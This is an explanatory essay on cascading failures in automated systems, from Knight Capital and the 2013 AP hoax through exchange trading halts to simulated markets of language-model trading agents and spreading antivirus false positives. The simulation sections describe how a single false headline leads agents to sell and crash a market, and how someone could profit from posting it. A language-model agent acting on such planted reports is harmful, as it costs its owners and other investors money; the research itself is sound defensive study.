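Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. They may have suspected the new code because the trouble began on the day of the software change, a reasonable suspicion in most such cases. But customers' orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", and Power Peg was now the only code on those servers that responded to it. As a result, all eight servers were faulty instead of one.

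The technicians restored the old software, but the orders it received had changed. A rollback can fail this way whenever something outside the software has changed since the earlier version last ran. Designers of security agents tend to require human approval only for irreversible actions. Removing the new code would not have needed approval under that rule, because it was easy to reverse, yet it made the damage much worse within minutes.

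Knight had several chances to stop the fault sooner. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and included the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. After the open, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block an order, and Knight's unwanted positions eventually came to more than 3,000 times that amount. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so staff had to know it already, and the screen lagged when trading was heavy.

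In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls that would block erroneous orders and orders beyond a preset amount of capital. Knight reviewed itself against this rule in 2011 and concluded that it complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost almost $7.5 million after a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices on a live market. According to the SEC, Knight then changed only what would prevent the exact same problem from recurring.

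### Why Knight paid most of the cost

In 75 stocks, Knight's erroneous trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The SEC found that some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have and some got better ones.

Most of the money Knight lost went to the people who sold shares to it. If a share normally costs $10 and the router buys without stopping until the price reaches $11, it might pay $10.50 on average. When the router stops, the price falls back to $10, and Knight has lost 50 cents per share to the sellers. Other investors who bought at the inflated prices also lost money, but Knight was by far the largest buyer at those prices.

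Other traders' reactions also limited the error's effect on prices. When a share rises 10% without any news, its owners have a reason to sell, and their sales hold the price down. In May 2010, by contrast, buyers withdrew as the selling grew, which made the fall worse. The SEC's order does not describe other firms' programs copying Knight's trades or leaving the market in large numbers. This is weak evidence that they didn't, since the case was about Knight's controls, not other firms' behavior.

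Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the 2010 rule. Knight's trading loss was larger than the settlement. The firm merged with another trading firm, GETCO, in July 2013.

The Knight episode was a fault in one system. Disconnecting the router in the first minute would have ended the unintended trading, and the SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to do that. Knight's own staff spread the fault from one server to eight, and the 4 million trades did not depend on any other firm's software reacting.

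### The false Associated Press headline, 23 April 2013

Shortly after 1 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about two minutes, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell roughly 140 points, or about 1%. The AP announced that its account had been hacked, the White House confirmed that the president was unharmed, and the index returned to near its earlier level within minutes.

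By 2013 some trading firms used software that scanned news for words such as "explosion" and traded on them before a person could finish reading the sentence. Regulators did not publish a reconstruction of those minutes like the ones for 2010 and 2015, so it is uncertain how much of the selling came from such programs. People trading by hand could have done some of it.

The main cause was a shared input. Suppose 100 firms each run a program that sells 10,000 shares when a trusted news agency reports an attack on the White House. Even if no firm can see the others' trades or any change in price, all 100 programs sell because each has the headline, and a million shares reach the market together.

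The sellers' agreement was almost no evidence that the headline was true, because they were all relying on the security of one password. If 100 firms had each sent a reporter to the White House and all of them had then sold, their agreement would have been strong evidence of an explosion.

It was nevertheless reasonable for each firm to sell. Suppose a program avoids a 1% loss by selling first when an alarming headline is true, and loses 1% by selling when it is false. Selling immediately is then profitable on average if more than half of such headlines are true, and the Associated Press had a far better record than that. A firm that waited for a second source would have sold later than its rivals nearly every time, and would have benefited only on the rare day when the report was false. A security agent that automatically blocks every address on a widely used list of malicious addresses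 relies on similar odds. The list is usually right, but any error in it affects everybody who uses it.

Traders probably reacted to one another as well. Stop-loss orders and programs that follow prices can trigger sales in response to a price drop alone. Market makers tend to lower their bids or withdraw when a wave of sales arrives, and this would have deepened the fall. How much of the 1% came from these reactions is unknown.

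The recovery suggests that traders' reactions to one another's sales were secondary in 2013. The denial removed the reason for most of the selling, and it reached traders as quickly as the hoax had. If the fall had depended mainly on those reactions, the denial should have helped less. The recovery isn't conclusive evidence, since some buyers might have decided that the shares were cheap before they knew that the headline was false. In 2010 nobody could have ended the crash by correcting a statement, because no false statement had started it.

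Running different trading models at different firms would have done little good if all of the models treated the same post as true. Using different sources of news would have helped more. Researchers have since given the same headline to simulated traders that run on language models, which is a useful test of whether newer software would be less likely to accept it.

The hoax was mainly a common-cause failure, with some interaction between traders on top.

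### How Limit Up-Limit Down works

A fall of 1% was too small to trigger the new safeguards on individual shares, which exchanges had begun to introduce two weeks before the hoax. These safeguards replaced rules from June 2010, under which the exchange that listed a share paused trading in it if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Those pauses depended on completed trades, so a single mistaken trade could stop trading in a share.

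The replacement, called Limit Up-Limit Down, prevents trades outside a permitted price range. *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, an SEC staff paper (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), describes how it works. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes, updated only when that average has moved by at least 1%. The permitted range, or band, extends 5% above and below the reference price for large companies and heavily traded funds, and 10% for most other shares. The bands are twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the day and near the close, when prices normally move more. Shares that cost $3 or less have wider bands.

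Suppose a large company's reference price is $100 at eleven in the morning, so its shares can trade between $95 and $105. A rush of sellers pushes the lowest offer down to $95. The share then enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds, during which it can trade only at $95. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel their offers, ordinary trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share declares a five-minute pause on every market, then reopens trading with an auction.

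Limit Up-Limit Down addresses one of the worst features of the 2010 crash, in which market makers left one by one while the sellers stayed. It stops everyone from trading a share at the same time, so nobody can sell it for a cent during the pause. But each pause covers only one security, and the system sets the price band from that security's own recent price, regardless of how many other securities have paused.

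Moise and Flaherty found mixed results from the first phases of the plan, in 2013 and 2014. Trading paused less often in larger shares than under the earlier rules, but more often in smaller ones. Exchanges cancelled about as many trades as before, or more, although the cancellation records include ordinary corrections as well as trades at plainly wrong prices. After a pause, prices tended to return to the range that had applied before it, which suggests that many pauses happened during a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers, as the designers had intended.

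A separate safeguard stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close.

### The opening on 24 August 2015

The first severe test of these rules came on the morning of Monday, August 24, 2015, after share prices had fallen by 3% to 5% around the world. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), a research note by SEC staff, reports that the E-mini future reached its own 5% limit before the share market opened, and the futures exchange paused it from 9:25 to 9:30. SPY, the large fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was back above its opening price.

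There were unusually many sellers and few buyers. In the first half hour, trading from market orders, which have no price limit, was 6.5 times the July average on the NYSE, according to the exchange's own review, *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016). It was 7.7 times the average on NYSE Arca, the sister exchange that lists most exchange-traded funds. Many of these orders seem to have been stop-loss orders triggered by falling prices. According to the SEC, the number of shares in displayed orders to buy or sell near the current price had dropped by more than 70% for the largest companies and by more than 90% for exchange-traded products, a category that includes the funds and some similar securities.

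Those products depend on traders who compare each one with its contents. Suppose a fund's share represents one share of company A and one of company B, and both closed at $50 on Friday. On Monday B trades at $45 and the fund at $88. If A were also at $45, the contents would be worth $90, and a trader could buy the fund at $88, sell A and B, and keep $2. This buying would push the fund's price back towards $90.

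But if A has not opened, the trader has only Friday's price of $50 to go by. The purchase makes money if A opens at $45 and loses $3 if it opens at $40. The trader can't remove that risk by selling A immediately, because there is little or no market for it. The sensible choice is to wait, which leaves the fund with one fewer buyer.

The NYSE relies partly on people to set opening prices on turbulent days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies that it lists. *US Equity Market Structure* (Novick, De Jesus and colleagues, 2015), a paper from the asset manager BlackRock, argued that market makers could no longer trust their pricing models because prices that normally move together had diverged. JPMorgan's shares dropped sharply, for example, while Morgan Stanley's did not. Many firms then stopped trading American share funds against the shares those funds held. BlackRock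 sells such funds and had a reason to blame the exchanges, but it also knew directly how its funds traded.

The late openings cannot be the whole explanation. Shares that had not opened on the NYSE could still trade on other exchanges, so some prices were available. QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100, traded far below the value of its holdings until 9:37, even though all the stocks it held had opened at 9:30. Wilson and colleagues used this case to argue that the NYSE's slow openings were at most a secondary factor. The NYSE had a reputation to defend, but the facts about QQQ came from the SEC.

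### Safeguards that set off more halts

Limit Up-Limit Down triggered 1,278 halts that day. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products. These products halted more than three times each on average, while 80% of all exchange-traded products never halted.

Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined what distinguished the funds that halted in another SEC staff paper, *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. Of the 926 exchange-traded funds they studied, 231 halted at least once. The quarter of funds whose trading volume had jumped the most from the previous four Mondays were seven times as likely to halt as the quarter with the smallest jumps. The funds that had lost the most waiting orders were five times as likely to halt as those that had lost the fewest.

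The strongest predictor of a halt was how closely a fund normally followed the S&P 500. The quarter of funds that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to halt as the quarter that followed it least. Part of the reason is that these funds had larger jumps in volume and lost more waiting orders, but the relationship remained after Gerig and Murphy controlled for both. Investors who wanted to sell the whole market quickly would have chosen these funds. The pattern would also fit halts spreading between related securities, since a market maker often offsets a purchase of one fund by selling a similar one, but the study did not test whether one fund's halt made another more likely. A fund's size, the dollar value of its usual trading and its usual number of waiting orders did not predict halts, so a regulator trying to identify vulnerable funds beforehand would have learned more from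 how closely they followed the market than from their size.

Many of the market makers whom the NYSE's consultants interviewed said that controls or market rules had kept them from buying as much as they wanted. They said halts in related securities had left them unable to offset their risks. Some feared that a market-wide halt would trap them with shares they had just bought, or that exchanges would cancel some of their trades and leave others standing. They also mentioned the automatic risk limits that their firms maintained under the 2010 rule that Knight broke. A limit that would have protected Knight from its own router could, on a morning like this, stop a healthy firm from buying when the market most needed buyers. These are the firms' own explanations, and a firm that held back out of fear might prefer to blame the rules.

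The halts also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015) pointed out in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that about 60% of them came while prices were rising from their lows. Suppose a fund worth $95 has fallen to $70, and its band is 10% wide on each side. Buyers return, but the price can rise only to $77 before trading stops for five minutes. If trading resumes each time at the price where it stopped, the next halts come at about $85 and $93. Three halts and at least 15 minutes pass before the fund can trade at $95.

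An auction could have shortened this climb by reopening the fund directly at $95. But NYSE Arca used limits called collars, which restricted how far the reopening price could be from the last one, to protect investors from auctions with few participants. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, the SEC's staff thought that Arca's narrow limits had restricted how quickly funds could rebound and may have led to more halts. The ICI, the fund industry's trade association, concluded that the halting rules had worked but that the exchanges had not coordinated their rules for reopening. Novick and colleagues reported that market makers also had to restart their pricing systems by hand after each halt, which added to the delay, and that many firms didn't have enough staff to do this for hundreds of securities.

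The market-wide safeguard never triggered. The official S&P 500 index uses prices from each share's home exchange, and it used Friday's closing prices for shares that the NYSE had not yet opened. The index therefore showed a fall of only 5.2%, while the shares held by SPY had fallen by about 8% at the prices other exchanges were reporting. With current prices, the index would probably have passed the 7% threshold, which would have stopped all trading for 15 minutes. A halt might have given traders time to work out what shares were worth, but it might also have made things worse, since SPY was already recovering by 9:40 and a halt would have stopped anyone who wanted to buy from doing so.

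### What exchanges changed after August 2015

By January 2016 the NYSE had decided to stop accepting stop-loss orders. This may have had little effect, because many brokers hold these orders themselves and send the exchange a market order when the stock hits the stop price. NYSE Arca had never accepted stop-loss orders and still received a very large number of market orders. Arca also widened its limits on auction prices and arranged to extend a halt automatically when buy and sell orders were badly out of balance.

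In April 2016 the SEC approved an amendment to Limit Up-Limit Down that changed the first reference price for a share with no opening trade. The system had used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, and the amendment replaced it with the previous day's closing price. Suppose a share closed at $40 on Friday, and on Monday the only quotes are a bid at $20 and an offer at $100. Under the old rule the reference price would be $60, and a band of 10% on each side would forbid any trade near $40.

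In January 2017, the SEC approved a further amendment on how shares reopen after a trading pause. Previously, other markets could start trading a share if the listing exchange had not reopened it within ten minutes. According to the fund company Global X, the new rules removed the periods in which securities could trade without price bands and standardised how exchanges reopen them. In the *LULD 2025 Annual Report*, the plan's operators saw no need to adjust the width of the bands and were working on bands for overnight trading.

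Wilson and colleagues also raised the idea of a market-wide halt triggered by the number of securities already halted, though they listed it among proposals that needed more study. It would address a gap left by the other changes, under which each pause would still depend only on one security's price.

The selling on 24 August began in response to shared news, but the halts that followed are best described as an interaction cascade among protective measures. Each halt protected investors in one security but removed a price, or a way of offsetting risk, that traders in other securities needed. Market makers' accounts and the many halts during the recovery support this reading. Nobody has measured how many further halts each one caused, so it is unknown whether the gain ever exceeded one.

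## Simulated markets traded by language models

In 2013 some trading programs reacted to single words in a headline. A language model can read the whole post, consider who published it and wait for confirmation, so it might be harder to fool. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a September 2026 preprint, Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena of Texas A&M University gave three language models the Associated Press hoax and several other false reports, then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded as those models had. A simulation can run the same crash with and without the agents, which is impossible for the real crash of 6 May 2010.

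Wang and Saxena ran the experiment because of gaps they had found in 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of that code enforced a loss limit or a cap on holdings independently of the model.

### How three models reacted to news and falling prices

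The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model made 324 decisions, responding three times to each of 108 market descriptions. Each description gave a stock's recent prices and the model's holding of 300 shares. Half of the descriptions added an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The price change over the previous five minutes ranged from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, and the model had either just bought its shares or already lost 3% on them.

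When the report was present, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. Without the report, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just dropped 6% and it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money.

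The results for the hoaxes were more mixed. All three models sold everything on a fake 2000 press release that had cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold in at least 96% of cases on the Associated Press post and in at least 90% on a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on those two hoaxes, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. So a language model can be more careful than a program that scans for words, but Luna still sold on an unsourced report about an SEC investigation.

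Wang and Saxena had replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President" in the Associated Press post. When they restored the name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the post a hoax. It had apparently remembered the event, which would not help it with a new hoax.

### How the simulated market works

One stock trades in the simulated market for an hour, second by second. The stock is always worth $100, and "value traders" buy when the price is below that and sell when it is above, trading 80 shares a second for each dollar of difference. The price also moves by a small random amount each second, and it falls when more shares are for sale than buyers want.

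A steady seller therefore pushes the price down until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. One simulated program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The value traders buy that many only when the price is $2.50 below $100, and the simulated price fell by 2.6%. A second program, meant to resemble 2010, sells 220,000 shares in five minutes. By the same arithmetic, it should push the price down by about $9.17, and the simulated price fell by 9.2%.

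Sudden sales do more damage. In a calm market, each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004, so a single order to sell 300 shares lowers it by 12 cents. The effect is up to five times larger after a volatile minute, which imitates the loss of liquidity in 2010.

Wang and Saxena added between 0 and 800 agents to this market. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes, roughly the time one of the published designs took to reason through a trade. The agents did not all decide in the same second. Each bought or sold with the probabilities that one of the three models had shown in similar conditions, and any sale was of all its shares, in one order. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times and counted a fall to at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash.

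### One false headline

The false SEC report lowered the price by only 0.1% when no agents were trading. With 100 DeepSeek agents in the market, it set off a flash crash in only one run out of 50. The share of runs that crashed rose to 30% when there were 150 agents and to 92% when there were 200. Results for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these. Every run with 300 or more agents crashed, whichever model the agents followed.

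The 200 agents held 60,000 shares, half as many as the ten-minute program sold without causing a crash. If their sales had arrived evenly over four minutes, the price would have fallen by about 3%. But each agent sold everything at once, so the sales arrived in lumps, and each lump reduced liquidity, making the market more sensitive to the next. The 200 agents no longer caused a crash in any run when the simulation left out this loss of liquidity, or when each agent split its sale into four smaller orders. Even with split orders, 400 agents still crashed the market every time.

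Luna's agents never traded on price changes alone, yet the headline caused crashes among them at nearly the same rate as among the other agents. The agents did not need to react to one another's sales, because they all had the same false report. These crashes were common-cause failures, like most of the 2013 fall.

In one run with 400 DeepSeek agents, the price stayed at $100 for four minutes while the agents decided what to do. It then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes as the value traders bought. In runs like this, the agents sold 63% of their owners' shares for at least 5% less than the shares were worth. Anyone who bet on a fall before posting the headline would have made money without breaking into any of the agents.

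### Reactions to falling prices

The two large selling programs, run without false news, tested whether agents would also make a crash worse by reacting to prices. The ten-minute program lowered the price by 2.6% without agents, but it led to a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. The crashes grew through an interaction cascade, in which agents that were losing money sold as the price fell, which lowered the price further and gave other agents a reason to sell.

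The crash modelled on 2010 also deepened, from a 9.2% fall to 13.8% with 200 DeepSeek agents and 17.3% with 400. Gemini agents bought some of the falling shares, and with 800 of these agents the fall reached only 11.6%. Luna agents had no effect.

When 400 DeepSeek agents made a decision every 60 seconds instead of every 240, with no other safeguard added, the depth of the crash doubled to 35.9% because they sold before the market had absorbed the earlier sales. Security companies often present speed as the main advantage of automated response.

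These results depend on how often each model chose to sell, and Wang and Saxena had only nine answers for each combination of price change, headline and profit or loss. They tested how much this mattered by drawing new samples from those answers. For 400 DeepSeek agents, the deepened crash stayed between 15.8% and 18.1% in most samples, so that finding is fairly stable. But with 800 Gemini agents, the smaller selling program caused a crash in anywhere from none to all of the runs. The study therefore gives little idea of how Gemini would behave in a slow decline.

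### Freezing agents and making them sell

Wang and Saxena next tested three controls, none of which relied on the language model's judgement. The first froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after the price fell unusually sharply within a minute. The second limited each agent to its original 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3%. The third let an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The table shows the average price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents, and includes the trading pause that American exchanges use.

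| Control | False headline | Ten-minute selling program | Crash modelled on 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit that stops the agent | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The freeze worked against all three shocks. In the crash modelled on 2010, the price still fell by 9.2% because the freeze did not stop the large sellers, but the agents no longer made the fall worse. The freeze did not require slower agents or a greater variety of models.

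The freeze sometimes stopped agents when nothing was wrong. The random part of the price moves by about a cent a second, so the freeze could be triggered by a fall of less than 25 cents within a minute, which two or three agents selling together could cause. In an hour without any shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A less sensitive trigger reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5 and still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

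Requiring a second source stopped the agents from selling on the headline but did not change how they reacted to prices. The requirement also depends on the second source being independent. When a second outlet had copied the report and half of the 400 agents accepted it as confirmation, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. Checking only the name of the source would probably not have caught the historical hoaxes, which came through a news agency's hacked account, verified social media accounts and a press release service.

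The result on loss limits is the most useful for designing automatic safeguards. A limit that stopped an agent from trading prevented it from amplifying the crash modelled on 2010. When Wang and Saxena instead tried a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, which made the agent sell its shares, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. Each wave of sales triggered the next, as with the stop-loss orders of 2010.

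The agents in these runs together held 120,000 shares, as many as the program that lowered the price by 2.6% over ten minutes. At the calm-market rate, selling all these shares at once would lower the price by $48. Because the agents sold within moments of one another, a gain above one turned a manageable amount of selling into a collapse. The order freeze did not help because the stop-loss sales bypassed it.

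Both limits would look sensible in a test of a single agent, because each protects its owner from a larger loss. The stop-loss even appears safer, since it gets the owner out of a falling stock. The difference appears only when many agents use the same rule. A security agent that isolates more machines as alerts accumulate resembles the stop-loss, while one that stops acting and calls a person resembles the trading limit. Freezing is riskier for a security agent, however, because it may leave a real attacker free to continue, while a frozen trading agent at worst misses a sale.

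Wang and Saxena also considered whether a freeze would trap investors when bad news was true. They lowered the stock's real value by 8% and found that 400 agents without controls pushed the price about 10% below the new value. Investors whose agents sold near the bottom did worse than those who held on. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

### Why the exchange pause did not start

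The exchange trading pause, Limit Up-Limit Down, never started in the 300 runs that combined it with the false headline. Its price band depends on a recent average, so the band follows the price down if the fall is gradual enough.

If a stock falls evenly from $100 to $92 over four minutes, its average price over the last five minutes is $96.80, because the average still includes a minute at $100. A 5% band around that average reaches down to $91.96, just below the current price, so the stock has lost 8% without touching the band. The agents' sales took about four minutes and caused a fall of roughly this size.

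The simulated stock had the 5% band used for large companies, although Wang and Saxena compare its depth to that of a thinly traded share. Such a share would usually have a 10% band, which is even harder to reach. In the crash modelled on 2010, the trading pause did start, about twice per run, and reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%.

### Mixed models and staggered timing

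Hammond and colleagues proposed using diverse AI models to reduce shared faults. In the simulation, mixing models helped only where the models responded differently. When the agents were divided equally among the three models, the headline still caused a crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400, because all three models tended to sell on it. But in the crash modelled on 2010, the mixture reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.8%, because a third of the agents followed Luna and ignored prices.

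Giving the agents different investment styles also had mixed effects. Wang and Saxena told each model to act as one of five kinds of investor, such as a cautious retiree or a day trader. The headline then caused a crash in only 4% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents, but still in all runs with 400. One of the five styles was a momentum trader, who sells when prices fall, and this made Luna's agents dangerous in a new way. With 400 of them, the ten-minute selling program now caused a crash in every run.

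Timing made a larger difference. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. Spreading the sales out gave the value traders time to buy. But 600 agents caused a crash in 97% of runs, so staggered timing only raised the number of agents needed to cause one.

The number was also higher in a deeper market. When the value traders were ten times as active and each sale had a tenth of the effect on the price, it took about 3,000 agents to crash the market reliably. That is only about 2% of the more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents that the brokerage Robinhood had reported by September 2026. But those accounts hold different stocks, use different models and have different owners, so it would be unusual for even 2% of them to sell the same stock within a few minutes.

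### Limits of the simulation

This preprint simulates one stock, and some of its assumptions make recovery easier than it would be in a real market. The stock's true value is fixed, and the value traders always know it. They never suspect that the price data are wrong or that someone else has better information. Many buyers left the market in May 2010 for those reasons. In the simulation, the price is almost certain to recover once the agents stop selling.

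The same assumption makes freezing the agents look safer. During a crash, the agents were mostly sellers, and the freeze did not affect the other traders who were buying. If most of the buyers were agents too, freezing all the agents might leave nobody to buy. Something similar happened in August 2015, when safeguards stopped market makers from buying as much as they wanted.

Other simplifications probably made the agents more dangerous. They had no memory, did not confer with other agents and could not learn that a previous sale had been a mistake. An agent that sold always sold everything at once. When Wang and Saxena replaced the measured probabilities with 10,003 live decisions by Luna, the market with 200 agents still crashed in nine of ten runs. But Luna is the model that ignores falling prices, so this check supports the main result much better than it supports the findings about agents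 reacting to one another.

The exact numbers of agents therefore mean little outside this market. The comparisons between rules are more informative, particularly the one between stopping and selling, because Wang and Saxena changed the rule but not the market.

### Investors who must predict one another

Agents running on language models do not always act alike. *Ex Machina*, a 2026 working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studied a mutual fund whose investors had to decide whether to withdraw early. The paper is in the European Central Bank's research series but carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the bank's views.

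The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can choose to withdraw. Anyone who does receives 1 immediately. Paying them forces the fund to sell assets at a discount, which costs the investors who stay. If *W* investors withdraw, each of the others later receives

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*)

where θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments do. Suppose θ is 0.6. An investor who stays receives 1.2 if nobody withdraws, exactly 1 if 20 others withdraw, and only 0.79 if all 29 others do. It is therefore sensible to stay if everyone else stays and to leave if everyone else leaves. Either outcome is possible when θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77. Below that range everyone should leave, and above it everyone should stay.

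Anand and colleagues first used programs that learned by trial and error through Q-learning. Each program kept one score for withdrawing and another for staying, and moved the score for its chosen action a tenth of the way towards each new payoff. After up to 500,000 rounds, the programs all withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above.

This agreement became harmful when the fund could fail. Staying now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise. The average payoff was unchanged, so in theory the programs should have behaved as before. But they now withdrew even at values of θ where staying was better whatever the others did. Suppose θ is 0.8 and a program has correctly learned that staying is worth 1.6 on average. Five failures in a row reduce its estimate to 0.94, which is less than the certain payoff of 1 from withdrawing. The program then withdraws and rarely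 stays again, so it has little chance to correct the error.

The language-model investors were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1 model with identical instructions. The risk of failure hardly affected them, because they compared average payoffs. They acted alike when θ was very low or very high, but in the middle range some withdrew and others stayed. In their written reasoning, some expected the others to cooperate, some expected caution, and some assumed that each of the others was equally likely to stay or leave.

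This disagreement disappeared when each investor received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the true value. All 30 predicted that the others would withdraw if their estimates were below some threshold, and followed the same rule themselves. When θ was 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, but only because their estimates differed. So the language-model investors could coordinate when they had a shared way of predicting one another.

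The two studies are consistent despite their different results. In the simulated market, the false headline gave each agent a reason to sell regardless of what the others did. In the middle range of the fund experiment, the right choice depended entirely on what the other agents did, and the instructions gave no basis for predicting that. A security agent that receives a warning about a malicious file is closer to the simulated market case, since it rarely has to guess what other companies will do before blocking the file.

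The fund experiment used one language model and one simple game, and wording affected the results. Fewer investors withdrew when Anand and colleagues removed every reference to funds and money. They conclude that regulators need to know the kinds of AI that firms use, and that markets need safeguards, such as trading halts, that work for all kinds.

### How much AI agents traded in 2026

These experiments describe what could happen if AI agents held a large share of a market. But the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* reported little evidence that financial firms used advanced AI in their core trading, or in any other way that would endanger the financial system as a whole. One reason was that firms considered such systems too unpredictable for important decisions.

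The committee nevertheless expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. It also pointed out that a firm deciding whether to use AI agents may ignore the harm to others, such as a market more prone to sudden moves. It asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, to study agents in payments and financial markets.

Members of Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of waiting to see what happened. In a letter reported in April (Insurance Journal, 2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, rejected this and described tests for herding that could make a sell-off worse. In June, she told an ECB conference that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). The Bank was running simulations with Germany's central bank and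 the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of agents lead to herding.

Wang and Saxena cite this speech as a public warning that AI agents could trigger a market meltdown. Breeden was more tentative, asking whether markets might need a switch that could stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

A survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), suggests that firms use AI widely but cautiously. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Among the 105 that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Firms that choose to answer a survey about AI may use it more than others, and the survey does not cover private investors who let an agent trade for them, as Robinhood's customers can.

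The Bank's warnings had become more specific by November. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that committee member Jonathan Hall thought trading agents might collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee's November assessment considered agents at different institutions responding to similar information or to one another. These correspond to the common-cause failures and interaction cascades in the simulated market, though the reports do not suggest that either had yet caused a crash.

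Safeguards may also be weaker in markets that AI agents have yet to enter. At the conference where Breeden spoke, the economist Tobias Adrian warned that automated trading could spread to private and fragmented markets (ECB, 2026). Trading halts and kill switches work best where one exchange can stop everyone, and these markets often have no such exchange.

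## False malware detections that spread between security products

Security products have no central exchange that could stop them all at once. Each antivirus company decides for itself which files are malicious, but many also take their rivals' decisions into account. They did this long before anyone built an agent on a language model, so there is a record of what happens when one of them is wrong.

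An antivirus product checks files with an engine, a program that compares them with a database of known malware and looks for suspicious features. When the engine flags a file, the product can quarantine it without human approval, so the product is a simple security agent.

### From one vendor's verdict to everyone's block

Much of the exchange between vendors passes through VirusTotal, a Google service that lets anyone upload a suspicious file. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), VirusTotal computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and checks its records for a match. If there is none, it sends the file to 71 outside security companies and stores their answers for other users to look up.

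VirusTotal combines the engines' results but issues no verdict of its own, as Xiong and Zhang (2026) note in *After the Party*. Users therefore settle disagreements between engines by choosing a threshold, such as treating a file as malicious if at least three engines flag it.

VirusTotal also forwards to antivirus laboratories "the malware they fail to detect", according to its explanation quoted in a post on the MalwareTips forum. So a vendor whose engine found nothing wrong with a file may receive that file because other vendors' engines flagged it.

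Suppose vendor A mistakenly flags an accounting program. Vendor B's system accepts any detection by a respected rival, so it adds the program to its own database. Vendor C, which requires two flags, then adds it too, followed by vendor D, which requires three. Each vendor's next update sends the new entry to its customers, whose computers quarantine the program. The four vendors appear to agree, but only A has examined the file. If C had required three flags, the count would have stopped at two, so the spread depends on the mix of thresholds as well as on the first mistake.

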